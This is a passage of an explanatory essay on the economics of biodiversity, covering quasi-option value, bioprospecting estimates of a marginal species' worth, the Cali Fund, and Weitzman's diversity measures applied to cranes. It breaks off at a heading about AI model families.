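An owner who has just felled a stand can plant Douglas-fir, let the spruce regrow, or wait five years to learn from research whether the bad case is coming. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, planting Douglas-fir immediately is worth €531 per hectare. Waiting is best if the chance of the bad case is between 21 and 54 per cent. Its advantage is greatest at about 32 per cent, where waiting is worth €614 per hectare and letting the spruce regrow is worth the same as planting Douglas-fir immediately.

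Brunette and colleagues call this difference, €83, the quasi-option value. Like the figure in the OECD's definition, it is negative when acting at once is better. Under Arrow and Fisher's definition, the quasi-option value at the same point is about €260, because an owner who waited five years and learned nothing would have a plan worth only €354.

The result depends on how long the research takes. If it takes ten years, waiting is best only when the chance of the bad case is between 25 and 40 per cent, because the undergrowth becomes more expensive to clear and the trees lose years of growth. The study also assumes that the research will settle the question completely, and acknowledges that five or ten years may be optimistic.

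The irreversible loss in this study is the money and time the owner spends on the wrong tree, not the extinction of a species. The study is still a useful guide to how much can be gained by waiting. When the odds most favour waiting, it improves on the best immediate choice by about 16 per cent, but over most of the range of probabilities the owner should not wait at all.

A 2002 study of Costa Rica, described in the OECD chapter, found a similar result for larger forests. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but QOV mattered much less than how much the forest is worth to people in other countries and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer.

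### The safe minimum standard

Some economists prefer a rule that does not need these calculations. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard of conservation. For a species, this means keeping enough individuals and habitat for the population to recover. Richard Bishop restated the rule in 1978, saying that society should meet the standard unless the social cost is unacceptably high.

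The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same land. On Fisher and Hanemann's figures, a planner should clear the Jalisco mountainside if doing so brings in more than $328 million extra in the first period. Under Bishop's rule, the planner would keep the plant even then, unless society found the cost intolerable. The rule also protects species that nobody will ever study, which have no QOV.

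The rule's weakness is that it doesn't define "unacceptably high." Economists first tried to justify the rule by minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Richard Ready and Bishop showed in 1991 that minimax can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a disease would cost 100 and saving a plant costs 5. If the plant is known to contain a cure but the disease may never come, the worst loss is 5 if the plant is saved and 100 if it is not, so minimax favours saving it. If the disease is certain to come but the plant may not contain a cure, the worst loss is 105 if the plant is saved and 100 if it is not, so minimax favours letting it die out, however likely it is to contain a cure. Most unstudied species are more like the plant in the second case.

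The standard is better understood as a decision about the burden of proof. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 works roughly this way. It forbids federal agencies to put a listed species at risk, but since 1978 a committee of senior officials has been able to exempt projects whose benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives. A legislature might choose such a rule because it doubts that officials can estimate option values honestly, or because it thinks causing an extinction is wrong.

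### How official bodies use the idea

The OECD treats quasi-option value as a reason to include waiting among the choices in a cost-benefit study. It gives no standard figure and says the size of the gain is an empirical question with few examples.

Surveys offer some evidence that people care about learning. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They implicitly wanted compensation for giving up the chance to learn more before acting, and the amount exceeded 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. In a survey about a wetland in Sardinia, people who heard that scientists might learn more about it were willing to pay extra for cautious plans. The prospect of learning thus counted against an environmental project in Iowa and in favour of one in Sardinia.

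IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, uses the idea more broadly. In the summary of its 2019 global assessment, it says that the diversity of nature maintains humanity's "ability to choose alternatives in the face of ...". It also lists the maintenance of options among nature's contributions to people. Its 2022 assessment of values links biodiversity to insurance and to option values, meaning possible future uses and benefits.

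This claim concerns the variety of life as a whole and does not depend on any particular decision or piece of research. It can support a general policy of slowing extinction, but a government cannot use it to decide whether to save one species at a given cost.

Other guidance distinguishes less clearly between option value and insurance value. *The economics of valuing ecosystem services and biodiversity* (2010), from The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, describes insurance value as closely related to option value and defines it as the value of ensuring that an ecosystem does not change irreversibly for the worse. *Toward a relational biodiversity economics* (2025) lists option value as one part of total economic value and describes insurance value as an addition to it. An analyst who follows both could count the same protection twice, once as an option and once as insurance.

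## What one more species is worth

A plant with a small chance of containing a valuable drug is worth less than that chance multiplied by the value of the drug, because researchers have hundreds of thousands of other plants to test, and if one of them yields the drug first, nobody needs this one. With so many options, each one is worth little, which is the strongest quantitative challenge to the conservation argument.

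In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) estimated the most a drug company would pay to keep a marginal species, meaning one more species in a collection that already has many. They found the amount was modest even on favourable assumptions.

### Rare or redundant

Suppose a company is looking for one drug among N species. Each species has the same probability p of supplying it, each test costs c, and a success earns R. The company stops testing once it finds the drug. One more species is then worth

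v = (pR − c)(1 − p)^N

The first bracket is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second term is the probability that all N others have failed, the only case in which the company would test it.

Simpson and colleagues used p = 0.000012 (about 1 in 83,000), R = $450 million, c = $3,600 and N = 250,000, roughly the number of known plant species. The expected profit from a test is 5,400 − 3,600 = $1,800, and the chance that all the others fail is about 5 per cent. One more species is therefore worth about $90 per search.

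All of that $90 is quasi-option value, because it depends on the company learning whether the other species have failed before it decides whether to test this one. If the company had to decide now, it would expect to earn 0.05 × 5,400, or about $270, from a test costing $3,600. It would not run the test, and the extra species would be worth nothing to it.

The value changes with the odds of success as follows.

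| Chance that a species supplies the drug | Expected profit from a test | Chance that all the others fail | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | $0 | 13.5% | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $900 | 8.2% | $74 |
| 1 in 83,333 | $1,800 | 5.0% | $90 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $5,400 | 0.7% | $36 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $18,900 | 0.0004% | $0.07 |

An extra species is unlikely to yield a success if successes are rare, and it is redundant if they are common. In a 1997 article for Resources for the Future, Simpson illustrated this redundancy with caffeine, which occurs in both tea and coffee, so someone who has found it in one doesn't need the other.

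Setting the derivative of v with respect to p to zero gives the probability at which the value is highest:

p = (R + Nc) / (R(N + 1)) ≈ 1/N + c/R

With these figures, the species is worth most when the probability is 0.000004 + 0.000008 = 0.000012, which is what Simpson and colleagues used. Given their values for N, R and c, no other probability could make it worth more than $90. Uncertainty about the probability cannot raise the expected value above $90 either, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

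The low price applies only to small losses. On the same figures, the 250,000 species together are worth about $143 million per search, or $570 each on average. *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (Simpson and Sedjo, 1996) compares this with the paradox of diamonds and water, in which water is far more useful than diamonds but cheaper because there is so much of it.

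Each species also becomes more valuable as others disappear. Losing half of them would cost about $26 million per search, more than twice the $11 million found by multiplying $90 by the 125,000 species lost. That is still only 18 per cent of the total value.

### From species to land

Simpson and colleagues assumed that companies run 10.52 searches a year forever, and used a discount rate of 10 per cent, which makes a dollar a year worth $10 today. At about $90 per search, one more species is then worth about 90 × 10.52 × 10, or $9,400. Governments, however, usually protect land rather than single species.

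To convert this into a price for land, they used the species–area curve, a standard rule in ecology. The number of species n in an area A is

n = αA^z

where α depends on how rich the region is and z is about 0.25. Losing half of a habitat then eliminates only about 16 per cent of its species. The loss from clearing one hectare is z multiplied by the number of species per hectare.

Western Ecuador, the richest of the 18 regions in the study, had 0.00875 endemic plant species (those that grow nowhere else) per hectare. Clearing one hectare there would eliminate 0.25 × 0.00875 = 0.0022 species, or one species for every 457 hectares. At $9,400 a species, the hectare is worth a one-time payment of about $21 to drug companies. In some other regions, a hectare is worth only pennies.

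The $90 figure also leaves out the time that testing takes. A laboratory that could test 25,000 species a year would reach the last one after ten years, and discounting at 10 per cent would cut that species' value to about $35. Some conservationists hoped that investment in faster testing would raise the price of species. Simpson and Sedjo thought this unlikely, because if the last species were worth much, companies would already have paid to reach it sooner.

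### Does it help to know where to look?

Rausser and Small (1999; journal version 2000) objected in *Valuing Research Leads* that nobody searches a large collection in random order. Biologists know that plants, unable to run from predators, have evolved a wide range of chemical defences, and that such defences are especially well developed in deserts, rainforests and coral reefs. After screening the venom of only seventy snake species, researchers found an anticoagulant that went on to human trials. Companies also spend heavily to collect samples from remote places, which would make little sense if every place were equally promising.

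Rausser and Small therefore gave each lead its own probability of success and assumed that researchers test the most promising first. A company will pay extra for a promising lead to avoid the cost of testing poor ones, and Rausser and Small called this extra payment an information rent. Treating each hectare as a lead, they valued land in western Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare, more than 400 times the earlier estimate. At that value, drug companies might pay for conservation themselves.

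Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested this explanation by keeping Rausser and Small's figures and changing only the order of the search. The hectare was still worth $8,836 when they shuffled the leads at random, and $8,455 when they put the worst leads first.

The order matters so little because most of a lead's value comes from the chance that it succeeds when every other lead fails, and that chance is the same wherever the lead comes in the order. This accounts for about $8,543 of the $9,177, and the remaining $634 comes from saving on tests.

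Nearly all of the gap between $21 and $9,177 came from the other figures that the two teams had put into their models.

| | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on the value of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species available to test | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| z in the species–area curve | 0.25 | 1 | × 4 |
| Searches a year | 10.52 | 26.43 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |
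| Value today of $1 a year | $10 | $11 | × 1.1 |

Together these differences multiply the value by 344, from $21 to $7,095. Allowing some regions to be more promising than others raises it to $8,836 even if the search is random, and searching the leads in the best order adds the last 4 per cent. The difference in discounting came from a coding error.

The number of species has the largest effect. Rausser and Small counted only species in the 18 regions, which assumes there is nothing to test anywhere else. With so few species, a search fails 62 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the earlier study, so the company is much more likely to need the extra hectare. Setting z to 1 also means that clearing half a region eliminates half its species.

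Rausser and Small's idea is more powerful when knowledge rules species out. Suppose biologists could show that only 50,000 of the 250,000 species might contain the drug, and that each of those was five times as likely to contain it as they had previously thought the average species was. An additional species from the promising group would then be worth about $1,165 per search instead of $90, and the other 200,000 would be worth nothing. Costello and Ward accept that such information may have considerable value. It would strengthen the case for protecting some places and weaken it for the rest.

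### Estimates from better evidence

Neither team had tried to defend its figures in detail, since both papers were mainly about theory. Costello and Ward collected ranges for each figure from published research, government reports and testing laboratories. For example, they put the cost of a test at $4,000 to $18,000 and the chance that a plant leads to a drug at between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 1,000. They then took five evenly spaced points from each range and calculated the value of land for every combination.

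In New Caledonia, which has the most endemic plants per hectare in the updated figures, the average estimate was $1.23 a hectare, and the most favourable combination of inputs gave $300. Allowing some species to be more promising than others, and assuming that companies test the best first, raised the average to $14, with 5 per cent of estimates above $65.

These low averages depend heavily on the odds of success. At odds of 1 in 40,000, the expected number of species containing the drug is about six out of 250,000. At the next point in the range, about 1 in 3,700, the expected number is 67, and one more species is practically worthless. Four of the five points therefore add almost nothing to the average.

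Simpson and colleagues' odds of 1 in 83,000 lie outside the range. Using those odds in Costello and Ward's most favourable combination raises the value from $300 to more than $3,000 a hectare. Costello and Ward found no published estimate of the odds that low, and the combination also requires a discount rate of 1 per cent. Still, $21 is an upper limit only for a particular payoff, test cost, discount rate and number of species.

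Companies have behaved much as the low estimates predict. In the best-known bioprospecting agreement, the drug company Merck invested less than $5 million with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute. The institute's first commercial successes came in 2005 with another company, Diversa, which developed a fluorescent protein and an enzyme for processing cotton.

Land would be worth more after a mass extinction. If only 62,500 plant species survived, Costello and Ward's average value for the richest land would be $700 a hectare. Drug companies might then pay for conservation in some places, but only after most plant species had gone extinct.

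### Benefits that companies do not count

A company's willingness to pay leaves out the benefit to patients who would have paid more for a drug than its price. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, added this benefit and treated drugs as partial substitutes. They valued the marginal species at about $33,000, and land at from $29 a hectare in California to $2,888 a hectare in western Ecuador.

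The figure for Ecuador is about 140 times the earlier $21. The higher value per species accounts for a factor of only 3.5. The remaining factor of 40 arises because Simpson and Craft counted ten million species of all kinds instead of 250,000 plants, and assumed each was equally likely to yield a drug.

Simpson and Craft's value per species is also sensitive to the ratio of research costs to expected industry profits. They took this ratio to be about one third, but their own totals, $1.5 trillion of research and $4 trillion of profits, give 0.375, which would halve the value to about $17,000. The value falls to zero if the ratio reaches five twelfths (about 0.417), because an extra species then mainly encourages companies to spend too much on searching.

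One study estimated that losing a quarter of all species would cost about $111 billion in lost drugs, or 0.4 per cent of one year's world output at the time. It concluded that the search for drugs could justify protecting some remote land with few other uses, but not a general policy of paying to preserve habitat.

None of these models can price a use that nobody has imagined, because they take the payoff as known. Yet a small chance of a very large payoff can matter a great deal. If the original formula included a 1 per cent chance that a search would be for something worth $45 billion instead of $450 million, one more species would be worth about $356, four times as much as before. Nobody knows the right chance, so the formula neither rules out a much higher value nor gives evidence for one.

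Drug research is also only one use of a species. In his 1997 article, Simpson argued that conservationists should rely on stronger reasons than the search for drugs, and he listed other benefits such as timber, fish, erosion control and a stable climate, as well as aesthetic, ethical and spiritual ones. The low prices do not apply to a species that researchers already have good reason to study, such as the perennial corn of Jalisco.

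### When the data outlive the organism

Since these studies, it has become routine to read an organism's genetic code and store it in a public database. Governments call this data digital sequence information. Companies can use it to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops, and it remains available even if the species dies out.

Like stored seed, sequence data make extinction less final for some purposes, but an imperfect copy can be worth much less than the living species. Suppose a stored sequence gives a company 80 per cent of the living plant's chance of supplying a drug, at the same cost per test. In the original formula, the plant is worth $90 and the sequence $36, so extinction still costs $54. The value falls by 60 per cent, rather than 20, because the company pays the full cost of each test for a smaller chance of success.

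Digital data also allow a company to profit from a species without paying the people who live where it grows. In 2024, governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, agreed to create the Cali Fund to collect payments from companies that use the data. They expect large companies in sectors such as drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and artificial intelligence to contribute, but not public databases or universities, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue.

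The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. Makowska-Curran, in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, used data on 21,690 companies to estimate that it could raise about $0.9 billion a year with realistic voluntary participation and $3.6 billion if every eligible company paid.

The fund opened in February 2025 and had received $1,000 by the end of that year, according to the *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) of the MPTF Office, the UN office that holds the money. All of it came from TierraViva AI (2025), a start-up that explained in a letter that it was too small for the fund's rules to apply to it. By 20 October 2026, three companies had contributed a total of $7,085 and two others had pledged another $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

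These receipts are a poor measure of what species are worth. Contributions are voluntary and companies get the same data whether they pay or not, so a company has little reason to pay if its competitors do not. Companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend the money, and fear having to pay again under national laws. A drug industry federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

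If the fund did work, it would avoid part of the problem that Simpson and colleagues identified. A charge on profits could raise a large sum even if one more species were worth almost nothing to a drug company. Spread evenly over the 75 million hectares of the 18 regions in their study, $1 billion a year would come to about $13 a hectare. At their discount rate, those payments would be worth about $134 a hectare today, more than six times their estimate for the richest region.

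Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still nearly empty when governments discussed it again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision from the conference president, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme. It would have allowed early payments only once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

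## Why difference counts for more than number

A farmer has one field and keeps seed of two varieties of a crop. Each variety will prove to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. The farmer will find out which before planting and will then sow only the better one. A single variety is worth 50 on average. If the two values are independent, at least one variety will be worth 100 three times in four, so the pair is worth 75. If the correlation between them is ρ,

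Value of the pair = 75 − 25ρ

The second variety therefore adds 25(1 − ρ). It adds 12.5 when the correlation ρ is 0.5 and nothing when the two varieties always succeed or fail together. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, ρ is −1 and the second variety adds 50, because the farmer always has one that succeeds.

All of this gain is quasi-option value. A farmer who had to sow before learning anything would get 50 on average from either variety, so the spare would add nothing to that average, however correlated the two varieties were.

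Collecting more varieties is a poor substitute for collecting different ones. Suppose that half the time a single cause, such as the weather, makes every variety succeed or fail together, and that otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. Any two varieties then have a correlation of 0.5. Two of them are worth 62.5, three 68.75 and ten just under 75. However many the farmer collects, they are always worth less than two independent varieties, which are worth 75.

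### When a spare can take the lead

The drug-search models assign a low value to one more species because so many others could do the same job. Kassar and Lasserre (2002), in *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, argued that being replaceable can also make a species valuable, since an unused species may one day do the job better than the one in use. Their light-hearted example is a zoo that has room for one kind of elephant and shows big or small ones according to fashion. In a more serious case, several plants contain the same drug ingredient, and the manufacturer uses whichever is cheapest to process.

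In their model, species are perfect substitutes and society uses only the most valuable one at any time. The yearly value v of each species changes at random:

dv = αv dt + σv dz

Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility, and dz is a random shock over a short time dt. The shocks to two species have a correlation of ρ. Keeping a species alive costs a fraction k of its value each year, whether or not anyone uses it. If the payments stop, the species is lost for good. While species 1 leads and both survive, society receives v₁ − kv₁ − kv₂ a year.

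Kassar and Lasserre solved the model for two species with a discount rate of 8 per cent, growth of 4 per cent, upkeep of a quarter of each species' value, σ² = 0.02 and no correlation. A single species that now yields 1 a year is worth (1 − 0.25)/(0.08 − 0.04) = 18.75. A second species with the same yield would cost 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 to keep for ever, but society could switch to it if it became the more valuable of the two, and stop paying for it if its value fell too far below the other's. These two options are together worth 9.27, so the pair is worth 18.75 − 6.25 + 9.27 = 21.77. The second species adds about 3, or 14 per cent of the total.

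A spare species contributes its largest share when it and the other species are equally valuable, because two species of equal value are the most likely to switch rank. Without uncertainty, the spare would never become the more valuable of the two, and society should immediately stop paying to preserve it.

With these figures, society should give up the less valuable species once its value falls below 47 per cent of the other's. A species worth 2 is worth keeping beside one worth 4, but not beside one worth 5. Kassar and Lasserre report that keeping both is best over almost 53 per cent of a graph of the two values, which they interpret as more than half of the possible outcomes. We can infer little from this percentage about how often a real society should keep both, because an area on a graph is not a probability.

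Correlation has a large effect on both the rule and the gain. With everything else unchanged, their equations give these results:

| Correlation of the shocks | Share of the leader's value below which to give up the weaker species | Gain from a spare as valuable as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 4.2 |
| 0 | 47% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Volatility has the opposite effect, because larger swings make the two species more likely to change places. The thresholds depend on σ and ρ only through the product (1 − ρ)σ², so when ρ is 0.5, doubling σ² favors keeping the spare as much as cutting ρ to 0 does.

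At a correlation of 1, the spare is worthless only because the two species also have the same growth rate and volatility. Kassar and Lasserre describe this as the setting in which Simpson and colleagues found that perfect substitution eliminates the value of diversity. This setting requires that the preferred species never change. If one species responds twice as strongly as another to the same shocks, it can be more valuable in good times and less valuable in bad ones, so both may be worth keeping.

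Kassar and Lasserre's result is compatible with the conventional view, although they present it as the reverse. In their model, a spare species adds far less value than the first, and they argue that each further spare adds even less. The model therefore gives society a reason to keep a few strong contenders, but little reason to keep the 250,000th plant species.

It also assumes an ideal form of independent learning, in which society can always see what an unused species is worth and can switch to it at no cost. If people could learn an unused species' value only by using it, they might never notice that it had become more valuable than the one they were using.

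If upkeep is proportional to value, the owner never gives up the last species, because it always earns more than it costs. Kassar and Lasserre therefore also tried a fixed cost per species. Suppose upkeep is 4 a year, volatility is 20 per cent, and the other rates are as before. An owner who had to decide now or never would drop the last species if it yielded less than 2 a year, but an owner who can wait should keep it until it yields less than 1.44. When two species both have low value, a small lead justifies giving up the weaker one. When both are valuable, the lead must be proportionately larger, because giving up the wrong species would lose more while upkeep stays the same.

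### When people distrust the odds

Kassar and Lasserre assume that the decision maker knows only the odds of future outcomes. In *The Economic Value of Biodiversity Preservation*, Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers (2024) extended the model to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds. Someone averse to ambiguity gives extra weight to bad outcomes when the odds are unclear.

They measured this attitude with a number c, which is 0.5 for someone who trusts the odds and lower for someone more pessimistic. The decision maker then acts as if a species with growth rate m and volatility σ had

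Growth rate = m + σ(2c − 1)

Volatility = 2σ√(c(1 − c))

At c = 0.4, an investor treats a species with expected growth of 5 per cent a year and volatility of 30 per cent as if it were shrinking by 1 per cent a year, with volatility of 29.4 per cent. That lowers the growth estimate by 6 percentage points, compared with only 2 for a species with volatility of 10 per cent. Ambiguity aversion thus mainly makes the investor more pessimistic about growth, and it counts most against volatile species, which are the ones that ordinary risk makes worth keeping.

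In one simulation, Agliardi and colleagues found that keeping both species was best over about 44 per cent of the possible range of relative values when c was 0.5. The figure fell to 26 per cent at c = 0.45 and 16 per cent at c = 0.4. The same shocks drove both species, but one was much more volatile, so diversity kept some value even at a correlation of 1.

Subsidies also became less effective. When growers trusted the odds, a subsidy of 20 per cent of the volatile species' value reduced the range in which they would abandon it from about 31 per cent to 17 per cent, even with a rule that they leave a tenth of it unharvested. At c = 0.4, the same subsidy made abandonment only 2.4 per cent less likely. Agliardi and colleagues concluded that governments should keep conservation policy stable and clear, as well as paying for conservation.

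These percentages come from chosen parameters, not from observing farmers. The direction of the effect depends on what people regard as the bad outcome. Investors in the model fear that the spare will do worse than expected. Agliardi and colleagues suggest that the general public sees extinction as a loss from the present state, and so would want more conservation than someone neutral towards ambiguity.

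They also estimated correlations from market prices. The correlation was 0.56 between wheat and rice, 0.41 between the rare Italian Annurca apple and the common Gala apple, 0.15 between Golden Delicious apples and Decana pears, and −0.44 between cherries and Granny Smith apples. In the two-variety formula, adding rice to wheat would add 11, while adding Granny Smith apples to cherries would add 36. Real crops are not worth exactly 100 or 0, but the comparison shows why a grower might do better to add another kind of fruit than another staple grain.

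### Measuring how different a collection is

Unlike apples, unstudied species have no price records, so conservationists need some other measure of difference. In 1992, Weitzman proposed one that calculates the diversity of a whole collection from the distance between each pair of species. He applied it to the world's fifteen species of crane in *What to Preserve?* (1993).

For a collection S, the diversity V is

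V(S) = the largest value, over every member i, of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

Here d(i, S without i) is the distance from i to its nearest relative among the others. For each member, the formula adds this distance to the diversity of the collection without that member. The diversity of the whole collection is the largest of these totals. The diversity of each smaller collection is calculated the same way, down to a single species. Weitzman gave each crane species on its own a diversity of 680, its distance from the limpkin, the crane family's nearest relative.

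To measure the distances, biologists paired single strands of DNA from two species in the laboratory and heated them until they separated. Poorly matched strands separate at a lower temperature, and the distances are in hundredths of a degree Celsius.

The Eurasian crane and the hooded crane are only 7 apart. The black crowned crane of central Africa is 336 from the Eurasian and 388 from the hooded. Together, the three have a diversity of 1,075, the largest total in the last column.

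| Crane removed | Diversity of the other two | Distance to the nearer of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black crowned | 680 + 7 = 687 | 336 | 1,023 |
| Eurasian | 680 + 388 = 1,068 | 7 | 1,075 |
| Hooded | 680 + 336 = 1,016 | 7 | 1,023 |

If the black crowned crane died out, diversity would fall by 388, from 1,075 to 687. Losing the Eurasian crane would reduce it by 7 and losing the hooded crane by 59, even though the two are close relatives. They should be about equally far from the black crowned crane, so the difference between their distances from it, 336 and 388, probably reflects errors in the data.

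A collection can have more species than another and still be less diverse. The Eurasian, hooded, whooping, black-necked and red-crowned cranes form a group of close relatives, and by Weitzman's formula the five together have a diversity of 851. The Eurasian and black crowned cranes have a diversity of 1,016, though they are only two species.

### Which crane to save

Weitzman then asked how much each species contributes to the diversity expected to survive. He had crane specialists estimate each species' chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years, and assumed that extinctions were independent. He then calculated the diversity of every possible set of survivors and averaged the results, discounting the future at 2.5 per cent a year.

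The table gives two of his measures for five of the cranes. Marginal diversity is the gain from a small cut in a species' chance of extinction, with the cut the same size for every species. Conservation potential is the gain from making the species completely safe. Each measure adds up to 100 across all fifteen species.

| Crane | Chance of extinction | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
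|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 6% | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 1% | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 35% | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 35% | 4.5 | 10.7 |

The whooping crane was a well-known conservation cause in North America, where its wild flock had recovered from sixteen birds in 1941 to about 150. It scored low on marginal diversity because it has several close relatives, one of them very safe. The Siberian crane was just as likely to go extinct but had no close relatives, and its conservation potential was almost twice that of any other species.

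Weitzman called the result for the two crowned cranes a paradox. They are close to each other and far from every other crane, and the black crowned was about three times as likely to die out. Yet in the model, it was better to make the grey crowned crane safer, even at the expense of the endangered one. Suppose a conservation agency could move one percentage point of survival from the black crowned to the grey crowned. The chance that both survive would fall from 76.14 to 76 per cent, and the chance that both disappear would fall from 1.14 to 1 per cent. Both chances fall by 0.14 percentage points, but losing one of the two cranes reduces diversity by only 86, the distance between them, while losing the other as well removes a whole branch of the family, worth about 340.

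The swap makes sense only if raising the chance of survival by one point costs the same for both species. Weitzman thought a high risk was probably cheaper to reduce than a low one, and if costs are proportional to the risk, the paradox disappears. He had no reliable cost figures.

### Loading the ark

Costs are part of the ranking in Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, which imagines Noah deciding what to take on a boat with limited room. Each species gets a score:

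R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is a species' distinctiveness, roughly its distance from its nearest relative. U is the direct benefit people get from the species, such as food or the pleasure of seeing it. ΔP is how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that protection. Noah loads the species with the highest scores first, until the budget runs out.

Suppose a popular bird has distinctiveness D = 10 and utility U = 20, and a $1 million programme would raise its chance of survival by 10 percentage points. An obscure frog has D = 60 and U = 5, and the same improvement would cost $2 million. The bird scores 30 × 0.1 / 1 = 3 and the frog scores 65 × 0.1 / 2 = 3.25, so the frog ranks higher. Adding D and U requires them to be in the same units, so someone has to decide how much a unit of distinctiveness is worth.

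The ranking also treats each species' survival as separate. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, object that this suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a living ecosystem. Take a predator with total benefits (D + U) of 11 and its prey with 10, where protecting either costs the same and does as much for its survival. The original formula puts the predator first. But suppose each extra point of survival for the prey adds half a point for the predator, while each extra point for the predator takes a fifth of a point from the prey. Protecting the predator then scores 11 − 0.2 × 10 = 9, and protecting the prey scores 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5. (Allowing for feedback between the two divides both scores by the same number, so it does not change the order.)

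Courtois and colleagues generalised the formula to any number of interacting species. Their version requires an estimate of how each species affects every other, which is much harder to get than a table of genetic distances. For most threatened habitats, Weitzman's simpler score may be the only one an agency can calculate, but the agency should check for obvious dependencies between species before acting on it.

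### Does evolutionary distance predict usefulness?

Weitzman's measure shows how to preserve difference but not why difference is useful. Quasi-option value gives one reason, if distantly related species are less likely than close relatives to prove useful or useless together. Suppose the correlation between two species' values fell in a straight line from 1 at a distance of zero to 0 at a distance of 400. In the two-variety example, a second species at distance d would add 25 × d/400. If the first species were the Eurasian crane, a hooded crane would add 0.4 and a black crowned crane would add 21.

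The biologist Daniel Faith has long argued for a link between the differences among species and the options they preserve for the future. His measure, phylogenetic diversity, is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. Species inherit features from their ancestors and acquire new ones over time, so a set with more branch length should contain more distinct features, including some that nobody has yet noticed or found a use for. *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (Owen, Gumbs and colleagues, 2019), which Faith co-wrote, describes this store of features as a source of future options for humanity.

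Closely related species do not always share traits, and distantly related ones sometimes do. Tea and coffee are only distantly related, but both make caffeine, which they evolved separately. Tomatoes are edible, but they belong to the same family as deadly nightshade.

In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018) tested whether choosing species for phylogenetic diversity also captures functional diversity, the variety of traits such as body size and diet that affect how an animal lives. They studied more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. From each group of species, they chose the set with the greatest phylogenetic diversity and compared its functional diversity with that of randomly chosen sets of the same size. These sets had 18 per cent more functional diversity than the random sets on average,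 but less in over a third of the comparisons.

Mazel and colleagues called the strategy risky, but a decision maker who compares only averages, as the government in the valley did, would still prefer it to choosing at random. The more serious limitation is that random choice is a weak baseline, because an agency that already has data on traits could select for them directly.

Owen and colleagues replied that the test had misrepresented the argument, because features include far more than the functional traits biologists have measured. This is a fair point about unforeseen uses, but it makes the claim hard to test, since nobody can count unknown features.

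Known uses offer a partial solution. In *A global database of plant services for humankind*, Molina-Venegas, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) compiled the recorded uses of all 13,489 accepted genera of vascular plants, which include the flowering plants, conifers and ferns. They sorted 9,478 records into 28 categories, including food, medicine, timber and fuel. About a third of the genera had at least one use. In a related study that year, they found that sets of genera with the greatest phylogenetic diversity covered more of these uses than random sets.

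*Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, a critical overview, reports similar evidence from South Africa's Cape flora, where phylogenetic diversity predicted the distribution of economically and medicinally useful plants better than a count of taxa did. It also describes a study of plants in the Pyrenees that found a strong association between phylogenetic and functional diversity. But most of that association disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of species in each place, because places with more species tend to have more of both kinds of diversity.

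The plant records are more relevant to the conservation argument than data on body size or diet, and they support Faith's view. But they are still records of past uses. People have studied some plants far more than others, and a genus with a recorded use in medicine counts the same whether it supplies a folk remedy or a major drug.

An agency that accepts the case for evolutionary distance still has to choose how to measure it. *Measuring Evolutionary Isolation for Conservation* (Redding, Mazel and Mooers, 2014) examined eleven ways of scoring how isolated a species is on the evolutionary tree. Three pairs of scores were practically identical, but others emphasised different things, such as a species' unique history or its average distance from all other species. Lists of the top 100 species could differ by up to 85 per cent depending on the score.

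How distantly species are related may also matter less than the functions they perform. *The Economics of Biodiversity Loss*, by Giglio, Kuchler and colleagues, models an economy that depends on several ecosystem functions, such as pollination and water filtration. Many similar species can perform each function, but one function cannot replace another, so the last pollinator in a valley would be very valuable even if it had close relatives that filtered water.

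The best choice also depends on what people hope to find. *Conserving evolutionarily distinct species is critical to safeguard human well-being* (Molina-Venegas, 2021), a separate analysis of plant uses, found that useful species cluster within certain genera, and that close relatives often provide few benefits and mostly the same ones. A company looking for a cheaper source of a known drug should start with the relatives of the plant that already supplies it. A government that wants to keep open uses nobody has thought of would do better to protect plants from many separate branches.

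## Do different AI model families fail together?

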